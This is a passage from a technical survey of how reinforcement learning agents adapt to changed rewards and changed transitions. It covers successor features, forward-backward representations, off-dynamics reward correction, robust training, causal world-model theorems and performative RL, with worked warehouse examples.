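In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the method clearly outperformed alternatives on a sequence of navigation tasks and on a simulated robotic arm. Their framework assumes that the environment's transitions stay the same. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) points out that most work on transfer between rewards makes this assumption.

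### Preparing for any reward

The more ambitious goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is an agent that performs optimally on any reward function it receives at test time, without further training or planning. A small library of policies cannot do this in general, so the agent has to learn about a whole family of policies in advance.

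Forward-backward representations, by Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, are a prominent method. The agent first learns from transitions without rewards. It learns a policy π_z for each list of numbers z, together with two functions whose product approximates the successor table of every such policy:

M^(π_z)(s, a, s') ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s') ρ(s')

The forward function F describes where the agent will go, the backward function B describes the states it might reach, and ρ(s') is how common state s' is in the training data. When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes

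z = Σ_s' ρ(s') r(s') B(s')

which is the average of r(s')B(s') over a sample of old states. Multiplying the successor table by the rewards then gives

Q^(π_z)(s, a) = Σ_s' M^(π_z)(s, a, s') r(s') = F(s, a, z) · z

Training also makes π_z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own action values, which is the condition for an optimal policy. Touati and Ollivier prove that, with perfect training, the method produces an optimal policy for every reward function.

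In the warehouse, z could be the prices at shelf A, shelf B and the loading bay. For prices of 10, 6 and 10, F would give 0.81 visits to shelf A starting from the corridor. For prices of 10, 20 and 10, it would give 0.81 visits to shelf B, because the policy for those prices turns Right. The single successor table failed because it described only one of these policies.

Training is imperfect in practice, and a short list of numbers cannot represent every reward in a large environment. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states the guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. For example, if the robot's features count only pick-ups, no z can express a penalty for driving past a sleeping guard.

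The survey reports that forward-backward representations outperformed successor-feature methods across a wider range of settings, but that earlier zero-shot methods got worse when trained on small datasets with little variety. A later version reduces this problem by keeping value estimates conservative.

Training also depends on which rewards the designers expect. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that forward-backward features have no reason to be optimal when the designers know how likely different tasks are, because the designers could then optimize the features for those tasks. It also notes that the zero-shot framework assumes the agent fully knows the new reward. Suppose shelf B will pay either 0 or 30 from now on, with equal probability. A robot that uses the average of 15 goes Right every day and earns an average of 13.5 a day. A robot that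 checks the price on the first day and then chooses the better shelf earns an average of 18 a day after that.

Some objectives, such as dividing time evenly between two places, are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the original forward-backward method can miss the best policy for such objectives, and develops a variant that covers them.

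*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies training by first learning the successor table from recorded pairs of consecutive actions, then deriving policies for different rewards. This avoids learning a new table for each policy, but the table again describes the behaviour that produced the records.

### Exploring without rewards and relabelling old data

All these methods rely on transitions that the agent collected before it knew the reward. In reward-free exploration, the agent collects such data deliberately. The data must cover any route that a later reward could make worthwhile, so the agent usually needs more varied experience than it would to learn a single task.

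Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated how the type of exploration affects later learning. In one environment, a 10 × 10 grid, agents explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials in which reaching the goal gave a reward of 5. Agents whose exploration trials ended at the future goal learned faster in the rewarded trials than agents that explored freely, explored towards a wrong goal or did not explore. Earlier experiments with rats had found a similar advantage for exploration aimed at the right place.

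This result is plausible because a successor table learned during exploration depends on how the agent explored. However, the simulation also repeatedly replayed a step from the goal to itself to imitate the time animals spend confined there. This raises the expected visits to the goal and may account for part of the advantage.

Relabelling reuses old transitions more directly. The agent keeps each recorded state, action and next state, but replaces the old reward with one from the new reward function. If the robot's records contain a trip to shelf B with a reward of 6, the robot changes the 6 to 20 and trains on the records again. The transition is still valid because the door still leads to shelf B. If the entrances were swapped, the recorded next state would be wrong, and changing the reward would not correct it.

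Relabelling works only if the new reward depends solely on what was recorded. If the warehouse starts penalizing noise but the robot never recorded noise levels, the new labels cannot be computed from the old data. If the reward depends on human judgement, people must label the old steps, or label a sample of them to train a reward model. Relabelling also cannot add missing experience, such as a turn that does not appear in the records.

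The table compares what an agent needs after a reward change.

| What the agent kept | New information needed | Remaining computation | Policy it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values only | New rewarded experience | Learning values again | Optimal after enough experience |
| Successor table for one policy | Rewards of the states in the table | One multiplication | At least as good as the old policy |
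| Successor features for several policies | New weights, or enough rewards to estimate them | One multiplication per policy | At least as good as every old policy, with exact values |
| Forward-backward representation | Rewards on a sample of old states, or a description of the goal | An average, then one multiplication per action | Optimal with perfect training |
| Recorded transitions | A reward for each recorded step | Training on the relabelled data | Optimal with enough coverage |
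| Transition model | The new reward function | Planning | Optimal if the model is accurate |

### How people respond to changed rewards and transitions

People who rely on successor representations should make an unusual pattern of mistakes, and psychologists have looked for it. In a 2017 study, Momennejad and colleagues had participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Participants then saw only the later parts of the sequences, which had changed in one of two ways. In reward revaluation, the two rewards traded places. In transition revaluation, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Participants then said which starting picture they preferred, without having seen either changed sequence from start to finish.

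The change in rewards and the change in transitions each reverse which starting state is better. A planner should adapt to both changes, and a model-free learner should adapt to neither. A learner with only a successor table should adapt to the new rewards but not to the new transitions.

The study analysed data from 58 participants, who each played 20 games. They adapted to both changes, but significantly more to the reward change (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes the difference as slight and notes that participants were well above chance but far from perfect in both conditions. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine a successor table with planning, which would explain why they partly adapted to the new transitions.

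People might also be planners who learn about rewards faster than about transitions. To test this, a second experiment added policy revaluation, in which a new reward makes a previously unattractive later choice the best one. The higher price at shelf B in the warehouse with the gate is an example. A planner that learns rewards quickly should adapt to such a change, but a successor table for the old policy should fail.

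Among the 88 participants in the final analysis, the odds of switching to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The last two conditions did not differ significantly. This result favours a successor table for the old policy over a planner that learns transitions slowly.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a different pattern. It tested 520 people online, half of them with high-risk drinking habits. Participants chose among four paths through a ten-state environment, presented either as a bar with drinks to collect or as an apartment with hidden cash. They had 24 learning trials, then nine trials that started partway along the paths and revealed a change,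 and then five test trials from the beginning. The analysis included only people who had learned the best original path.

Across all participants, the estimated odds of adapting were 25 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation. The odds were 20 times as high after policy revaluation as after transition revaluation, and did not differ significantly between policy and reward revaluation. An ordinary successor table should fail at policy revaluation, so it cannot explain these results.

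Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have built a successor table for random choices. The task supported this by making everyone try each of the four paths once at the start. In the warehouse with the gate, a robot that turned Left and Right equally often would expect 0.405 visits to each shelf after taking the corridor. At the original prices, it would value the corridor at 0.405 × 16 = 6.48, less than the side door's 9. If shelf B paid 20, the corridor's estimated value would rise to 0.405 × 30 = 12.15. This is below the true best value of 16.2, but high enough for the robot to switch correctly to the corridor. If shelf A then paid nothing, the estimate would fall to 8.1 and the robot would wrongly return to the side door.

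A planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards also fits the basic pattern. Musial and colleagues favour the random-policy explanation partly because it fitted individual choices somewhat better. Participants also responded faster after transition changes (552 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (599), which extra planning does not easily explain. In the 2017 study, though, people took longer after transition changes. Musial and colleagues had not preregistered the random-policy models, and they say the data do not rule out the planner.

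Drinking habits made little difference, and high-risk drinkers did not rely more on successor-like learning, contrary to the study's prediction. Both groups seemed to rely on it less in the bar, where the odds ratio between reward and transition revaluation was 8.6, compared with 73 in the apartment.

Other mechanisms can produce similar behaviour without a permanent successor table. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the 2017 difference with a model that stores individual experiences and retrieves those from similar contexts. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* studies the possibility that people replay past experiences between decisions and use them to update their value estimates. Russek and colleagues had already combined replay with successor representations, which lets an agent adapt to changes that it could not handle with the table alone.

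The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the two kinds of change differ in difficulty than for any particular mechanism behind the difference. In these tasks, people adapted more readily to a distant reward change than to a distant transition change. The tasks differed in whether people could also revise their later choices, and this condition best separates the proposed explanations.

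### What success at many goals implies about the agent

An agent with a successor table has, in effect, a model of the transitions. Rearranging the definition of M gives

P^π = (I − M^(-1))/γ

so anyone with an exact table can calculate the probability of every move under the agent's policy. Agents that store no such table can also contain this information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds at enough goals in the same environment, its choices alone reveal the transition function approximately.

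The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other, and it sees the full state. It is deterministic and receives a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

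From such an agent's choices, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that force the agent to reveal which of two outcomes it should expect. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot can always come back and try again. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The robot's choice of button commits it to one of the two outcomes.

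If k is 50, more than 50 openings is much more likely, so a competent robot presses blue. If k is 90, it presses red. When asked about every k from 0 to 100, the robot changes its choice near 70, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of about 0.7. This procedure needs only the robot's first choice for each goal, so the robot does not have to push the door.

An imperfect agent can still make mistakes, but only when the two outcomes are about equally likely. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least 90% as likely as the other. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, both must be between about 47% and 53%.

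One hundred attempts correspond to a depth of 201, one subgoal for the button and two for each attempt. For the door, the maximum error is 0.046 if the agent is optimal and 0.065 if δ = 0.5. An agent with long goals therefore needs accurate knowledge even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the maximum error at the same depth is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

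The result requires planning over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability.

They also tested their method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The recovered transition probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

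Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose randomly, as long as δ is below 1/2. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. For example, one can ask the robot to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row. If the door opens 70% of the time, an optimal robot prefers three openings (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four openings (24%). These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.73. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

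More surprisingly, the result extends to partly visible environments, even for an agent that cannot distinguish any states. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, and that without a time limit an agent can achieve them by moving at random after its first choice. The agent needs to know which outcome is more likely, but not which state it is in. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

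These goals are unusual, which limits what we can conclude from the theorem about ordinary agents. Choosing correctly between 70 and 71 openings already requires precise knowledge of the door. A robot that only fetches items from a few shelves may work reliably without such precise knowledge. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably suffice. They also caution that recovering a model from an agent's choices does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

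The theorem concerns new goals in an environment with fixed transitions. Richens and colleagues use an earlier theorem about causal models to argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

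## Adapting to new transitions when the reward stays the same

When only the transitions change, what the agent learned about rewards is still correct, and usually so are many of the old transitions. Swapping the warehouse entrances changes where Left and Right lead at the junction, but the corridors and pick-ups work as before. An agent with separate models of rewards and transitions has to correct only two entries in its transition model before it plans again, and it can learn both by going through each entrance once. Action values and successor tables are harder to correct because they combine the old transitions over many steps.

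The agent rarely knows which transitions changed, and experience in the new environment may be hard to collect. A robot might practise for millions of steps in a simulator and then get only an hour on real hardware. Researchers call the old environment the source and the new one the target.

### Why reweighting states is not enough

Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.3 in the target. The source records contain 100 pushes, 90 of which opened the door. Importance weighting by state gives all 100 records the same weight because they start in the same state, so the weighted share of successes remains 90%.

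The weight has to depend on the next state as well:

w = p_target(s' | s, a) / p_source(s' | s, a)

A success now gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and a failure gets 0.7/0.1 = 7. The 90 successes count as 30 and the 10 failures as 70, which matches the target.

These weights become unmanageable over long episodes because the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. After ten pushes, a path's weight can be anything from 1/59,049 to about 282 million, so a few unusual paths dominate the estimate.

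### Correcting the reward

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) adds the logarithm of the same ratio to the reward instead of multiplying the data by the ratio. The method, called DARC, trains the agent in the source, but the changed reward steers it towards behaviour that will also work in the target.

The derivation compares two distributions over paths. The first describes ideal behaviour in the target. It makes a path more probable if the target's transitions make it likely and if its total reward is high:

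p(path) ∝ p(s₁) Π_t p_target(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) exp(r_t)

The second describes what the agent does when it follows policy π in the source:

q(path) = p(s₁) Π_t p_source(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) π(a_t | s_t)

The aim is to choose π so that q is as close as possible to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q − log p over paths drawn from q. The start-state probabilities cancel, leaving

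KL(q ‖ p) = −E_source Σ_t [r_t − log π(a_t | s_t) + Δr_t] + constant

where

Δr = log p_target(s' | s, a) − log p_source(s' | s, a)

Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the sum in brackets. Many standard algorithms already include the term −log π, a bonus for varied behaviour. The new term, Δr, is zero wherever the source and target have the same transition probabilities.

For the door, the correction is log(0.3/0.9) = −1.10 when it opens and log(0.7/0.1) = +1.95 when it stays shut. The agent cannot choose to fail, so it cannot collect the positive correction at will. In the source, the average correction for a push is 0.9 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 1.95 = −0.79. For any action, the average correction is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-state distributions, so it is never positive. On average, the correction therefore penalizes actions whose results differ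 in the target.

### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can estimate their ratio by learning to tell source experience from target experience. One classifier sees the state, action and next state, and the other sees only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log [p(target | s, a, s') / p(source | s, a, s')] − log [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)]

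Suppose the data contain 1,000 pushes from the source and 100 from the target, and the door opened 900 times in the source and 30 times in the target. Across all pushes, the odds that a push came from the target are 100 to 1,000, or 1/10. Among pushes that opened the door, the odds are 30 to 900, or 1/30. Dividing 1/30 by 1/10 gives 1/3, whose natural logarithm is −1.10. Among pushes that failed, the odds are 70 to 100, and dividing 70/100 by 1/10 gives 7, whose natural logarithm is +1.95.

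The second classifier removes the effect of having more source data. With only the first classifier, the corrections would be −3.40 and −0.36, so the agent would be penalized whether or not the door opened. In an experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, leaving out the second classifier made the results considerably worse.

### Where the correction fails

Eysenbach and colleagues assume that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. The reverse need not hold, so the target may have a wall that the source lacks. The fully swapped warehouse violates the assumption because Left leads to shelf B with probability 1 in the target and 0 in the source. The robot never sees that transition when practicing in the source. It sees Left lead to shelf A and Right lead to shelf B. Both transitions are impossible in the target, so both have a correction of minus infinity, and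 the robot has no basis for choosing between the doors.

Making the source more random restores coverage but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the entrances are swapped on 10% of days in the source and 80% in the target, and the robot has no sign to read. For either door, the correction is −1.50 when it leads to its original shelf and +2.08 when it leads to the other one, which averages −1.15 in the source. This average is the same for both actions, so the robot still prefers Left, although Right is better in the target (8.28 against 6.12).

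The scale of the rewards also matters. Suppose the space behind the sticking door is worth 10 and a detour is worth 5. In the source, pushing the door has a corrected value of 9 − 0.79 = 8.21, so the robot pushes it, although pushing is worth only 3 in the target. If all rewards were ten times smaller, the corrected value would be 0.9 − 0.79 = 0.11, against 0.5 for the detour, and the robot would correctly take the detour. If the rewards were very small, the robot would avoid the door even where pushing it is the better choice.

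These failures are consistent with the paper's guarantee, which applies only if the target's best policy earns a similar return in the source. The fully swapped warehouse does not meet this condition, because always going Right earns 9 in the target and 5.4 in the source. When the condition holds, the learned policy's return, including the bonus for varied actions, is at most 4R_max√(ε/2) below the best, where R_max is the largest possible return and ε measures the mismatch in transitions that remains along the agent's paths. For the sticking door, ε is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

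The method suits cases where the agent can avoid whatever has changed. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, each with a joint that worked in the source but not in the target, and on a fourth task where an obstacle existed only in the target. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat training directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. The obstacle task did not fully satisfy the coverage assumption, because the robot can bounce off the obstacle in the target but not in the source. On two tasks, continuing to train the source policy in the target worked as well as the method.

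They also trained a robot arm without the correction for its first 100,000 steps, while recording what the correction would have been. The recorded correction became steadily more negative, because the arm was learning to rely on the joint that would later fail. Once they added the correction to the reward, the arm learned to do the task without that joint, and after about a million steps the correction was close to zero.

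### Filtering and correcting old records

Sometimes the agent cannot practise in either environment and has only recorded data, with many steps from the source and few from the target. This problem is called cross-domain offline reinforcement learning. If the agent trained on the combined datasets, it would learn mostly about the source.

One remedy is to discard source records that don't fit the target. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (Wang, Hon and colleagues, 2025) first removes stretches of source experience whose states look unlike those in the target data, then gives the remaining transitions more weight the closer they are to target transitions. The second step is essential for a change like the swapped entrances, because a trip from the junction to shelf A contains ordinary states in both warehouses and only the action that produced it is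 wrong. The method had the best overall results of those compared under changes to gravity, joint movement and body shape. Its theoretical guarantee covers how consistent the learned values are with the target data, not the return.

Filtering wastes data when much of the source has changed. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the records instead. The method keeps the two states in a source record and replaces the action with the one that would have produced the same move in the target. A model trained on target data predicts this action from the two states, and a reward model adjusts the reward for the new action. In the warehouse, "junction, Left, shelf A" becomes "junction, Right, shelf A", which solves the case where the reward correction fails.

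With the sticking door, by contrast, replacing actions changes nothing, because the action is a push whether or not the door opens. As a result, 90% of the source records still show success.

The action model can also be wrong, since it learns from little data. When Yan and colleagues corrected every source record, results improved in some environments and became much worse in others. They therefore train a second model, which predicts the next state from the state and action, and keep the original record unless the correction makes the recorded move fit this model substantially better. The full method matched or beat strong alternatives in their experiments. Their theory supports it less clearly, because their upper bound on the remaining mismatch is the original mismatch plus the action model's error, which is no lower than the bound without any correction.

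### Learning the target's transitions

An agent could instead learn a model of the target's transitions and train in it. There is usually too little target data to learn such a model, and one trained on both datasets together will mostly reflect the source's transitions.

*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shares only part of the model between the two environments. One network represents the state, another predicts the next state, and both learn from all the data. Between them, a separate component for each environment represents the effect of an action. In the warehouse, the shared networks could learn what moving to shelf A involves, while the separate components could learn that the action for this move is Left in the source and Right in the target.

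The agent also learns one reward model from both datasets. This is valid because the model predicts R(s, a, s'), which is the same in both environments.

The tests used 200 times as much source data as target data. The method beat the alternatives by an average of 44% under changes to gravity and friction, and by 25% under changes to joint movement and body shape. It also trains on source records with corrected rewards, so the gains don't come from the transition model alone.

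If the designers know which changes are possible, the agent can infer during deployment which of them has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes each change as an intervention on a causal model of the environment. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of state and environment and updates these probabilities as it observes more. For tasks of limited length, the value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planners for partially observable environments rely on. This approach needs a model of the possible changes, but not a target dataset in advance.

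### Training for the worst case or for variety

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set U of possible ones. The agent values each action by its worst result within the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_(P in U) Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q(s', a')

The door has a value of 10 behind it, and the detour is worth 5. If the door might open with any probability from 0.3 to 0.9, its worst-case value without discounting is 3, so the agent takes the detour. This is right for the target, but if the door opened 90% of the time, the agent would get 4 less on average by avoiding it.

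Dynamics randomization instead trains the agent on many randomly chosen transition functions and maximizes its average return. If the door's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, pushing earns 6 on average, so the agent pushes. In the target, it earns 3 instead of 5. Eysenbach and colleagues note that randomization is often effective but sensitive to which properties the designers vary and over what range. An agent with memory could do better by trying the door a few times and adjusting.

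Neither method needs target data in principle, but a policy trained on target data may still need protection against further changes. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, tested such a policy on a simulated hopping robot. They trained it with an existing filtering method on full-size source and target datasets, then restricted the robot's joints further. Performance fell by 40.9% under a medium change and 72.4% under a hard one. With only a tenth of the target data, it fell more at every level of change.

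Their own method uses ordinary value updates for target records and worst-case updates for source records. It trains several transition models on the target data, predicts the next state with each, and uses the prediction with the lowest value. This makes the agent more cautious where their predictions differ.

The theory behind it uses a simpler version that considers every next state within a distance ε of the recorded one. If this range includes everything that can happen in the target, the method never overestimates the value of a source record's action, relative to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. It can underestimate this value by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where K limits how quickly values change with distance. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and K = 1, the maximum underestimate is 19.8. A larger ε protects against larger changes but can make the agent avoid good options.

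| Approach | Target data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward | Occasional practice in the target | The source contains every target transition, and the target's best policy also does well there |
| Filtering source records | A small dataset | Enough source records still fit the target |
| Correcting source actions | A small dataset | Some action in the target produces the recorded move |
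| Learning target transitions | A small dataset | The two environments share most of their structure |
| Worst-case training | None in principle | The set of transition functions includes the target |
| Dynamics randomization | None in principle | The range used in training resembles the target |

### What robust agents must know

The most ambitious goal is an agent that copes with many changes to its environment without retraining. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that such an agent must have learned a causal model, which describes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

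Their theorem covers a single decision. The environment consists of finitely many variables, including all common causes, and a known utility function scores the result. A change to the environment can set a variable to a fixed value or alter its value by some rule, such as moving an object two metres to the left, but the rule cannot depend on other variables. Changes can also be random mixtures of these. The theorem has three main premises:

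- The agent chooses well after every such change to every variable, when told what the change is.
- At least some changes alter the best decision. Otherwise one fixed policy would always work, and the agent wouldn't need to know anything about the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. Predicting the weather meets this condition, but moving a robot doesn't.

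If the agent is optimal, its choices are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its lost utility, and weak causal links may go undetected.

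The proof uses the point at which the agent's prediction changes. Suppose humidity affects whether a door opens, and an agent earns 1 for predicting correctly whether it will. When someone keeps the air dry, the door opens 70% of the time, so the agent predicts "open". Now suppose someone keeps the air dry with probability q and otherwise jams the door. The overall probability that the door opens is 0.7q, and an optimal agent switches to predicting "stuck" when this falls below one half, at q = 5/7. Anyone who observes the switching point can calculate the probability that the door opens in dry air, 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. Repeating the test in humid air gives a different probability, which shows that humidity affects the door. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through an example with the same numbers in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*.

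Richens and Everitt set aside changes of objective, though they prove that an agent with an accurate causal model could find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. But succeeding at many goals in one environment doesn't generally require the full causal model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that a transition function may not determine how parts of the state affect each other within a single step. Suppose that when a robot presses a button, a lamp lights and a lock opens at the same moment. The transition function is the same whether the lamp's circuit operates the lock or the lock operates the lamp. The robot doesn't need to know which is true to pursue new goals in the unchanged building, but it does if someone removes the lamp.

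The theorem doesn't directly cover most reinforcement learning, because of its third premise. Ceriscioli (2026) says in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that this premise restricts the theorem to a very limited set of decision tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version for agents whose actions affect the environment and applied it to sequential decisions in partly visible environments.

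The extension also has demanding conditions. An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, assumes that the agent is optimal and that the direct effects of the agent's decision are already known. For the warehouse robot, those effects include where Left and Right lead, which changes when someone swaps the entrances.

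The theorem also does not imply that training an agent on many environments will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that this is impossible if the training data are consistent with more than one causal structure. For example, records of a disease and its symptoms may be consistent with either direction of causation, but suppressing the symptoms with a drug would affect the disease only if the symptoms cause it.

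The theorem also applies only to agents that adapt without retraining. A robot that relearns its action values by trying both doors after every swap can adapt without modeling why the entrances changed. An agent that handles only a few kinds of change may need only part of the causal model. The model may be only implicit in the agent's choices, as with the theorem about goals.

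## Why transitions and rewards change together, and how to tell which changed

Most methods for adapting to a change in either the rewards or the transitions assume that the other stays fixed. In practice the two often change together, and Chen and colleagues note that robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily extend to combinations of changes. An agent whose return has fallen must identify which parts of its knowledge are wrong before it can safely reuse the rest.

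### One cause, two changes

Suppose a warehouse moves its robot's charging dock from one corner to another, and the robot's state is only its position. The robot now earns a reward for reaching the new corner instead of the old one, so the reward function R has changed. The transitions have changed too, because the robot can now drive across the old corner and comes to a stop at the new one. If the state also included the dock's position, the move would change only the start state.

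Designers also change rewards because the transitions have changed. After moving a robot from a dry floor to a wet one, they might add a penalty for speed. Eysenbach and colleagues' reward correction makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

The way designers write the reward can also tie the two together, since the average reward r(s, a) depends on P as well as R. If both change, the difference in the average reward is

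r_new − r_old = Σ_s' (P_new − P_old) R_old + Σ_s' P_new (R_new − R_old)

Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time on the dry floor and 50% of the time on the wet one, and the designers raise the reward for arriving from 1 to 1.8 to compensate. The first sum, which measures the effect of the changed transitions, is −0.4, and the second, which measures the effect of the changed rewards, is +0.4. The expected reward r(s, a) therefore stays at 0.9 although both P and R have changed.

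The size of each contribution depends partly on which change is counted first. Counting the reward change first, on the dry floor, gives +0.72 for the reward and −0.72 for the transitions. No single split is correct, because the two changes multiply each other.

### Both changes in the warehouse

The same interaction appears if someone swaps the warehouse entrances and also raises shelf B's price to 20.

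| | Original warehouse | Entrances swapped | Shelf B pays 20 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Left | 9 | 5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| Value of Right | 5.4 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Best action at the junction | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Loss from always going Left | 0 | 3.6 | 9 | 0 |

Either change alone makes Left the wrong choice, but together they make it right again, because Left now leads to the shelf where the reward is 20. The losses from each change alone add up to 12.6, but the loss from both together is zero.

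Correcting only one of the robot's models would be worse than correcting neither. If the robot learned about the swap but still believed that the reward at shelf B was 6, it would go Right and earn 9 instead of 18. It would make the same mistake if it learned the new reward but not the swap. A robot that noticed neither change would earn 18.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Suppose a third shelf, C, pays 6 and no door leads to it. Making the Right door lead to C instead of B does not change the best action, and neither does raising C's price to 20 while no door leads there. If both happen, going Right is worth 18, and a robot that keeps going Left earns 9 less than it could.

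Worst-case bounds add the two effects. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) bounds the change in a fixed policy's return by a reward term plus a transition term, much like the simulation lemma, and gives an example that reaches this bound exactly. Adding the terms is right for a guarantee, since both changes might reduce the same policy's return, but the sum is a poor estimate of the combined effect of two particular changes.

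### Environments that respond to the policy

Sometimes the agent's own policy causes both changes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) describes recommender systems that change both who uses a platform and how people use it, and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The paper writes the transitions and rewards as P_π and r_π because both depend on the deployed policy π. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which neither depends on π.

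In this setting, deploying a policy can make the agent's models of transitions and rewards wrong. In ordinary policy-induced shift, by contrast, a new policy visits different states, but the old transitions and rewards still apply.

A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more after the environment had responded to it. An example from Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic shows that these can be different policies. Suppose a website shows one of two videos at each step. If it shows video A with probability θ, the rewards are

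r(A) = 0.5 − 0.2θ and r(B) = 0.5 + 0.2θ

If the site always shows B, both videos have a reward of 0.5, so no change looks worthwhile and the policy is stable. Showing A a quarter of the time would give rewards of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, an average of 0.525. But a learner retrained on data from this policy would estimate a higher reward for B and return to showing only B.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under two conditions. The environment must respond smoothly, and the learner must include a strong enough penalty that favours spreading its visits over many states and actions. In their theorem, the necessary strength of the penalty grows in proportion to

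2ε_r + 5Sε_p

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to a change in the policy's visits. With ten states, the transition response has 25 times the weight of the reward response. This condition is sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper difference between the two responses. The learner may use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal's algorithm needs no assumption about how the rewards respond, even if they change abruptly. But the transition response leaves a gap from global stability that does not shrink with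 more episodes. This gap is at most about γε_P/(1 − γ)³, ignoring constants, where ε_P limits how much the transitions can vary between policies. No algorithm that observes only its own paths can guarantee a gap below about γε_P/(1 − γ).

Policies no longer have a fixed occupancy, so the learner cannot work out from its own trajectories how other policies would have performed. The same problem arises when an adversary controls the transitions.

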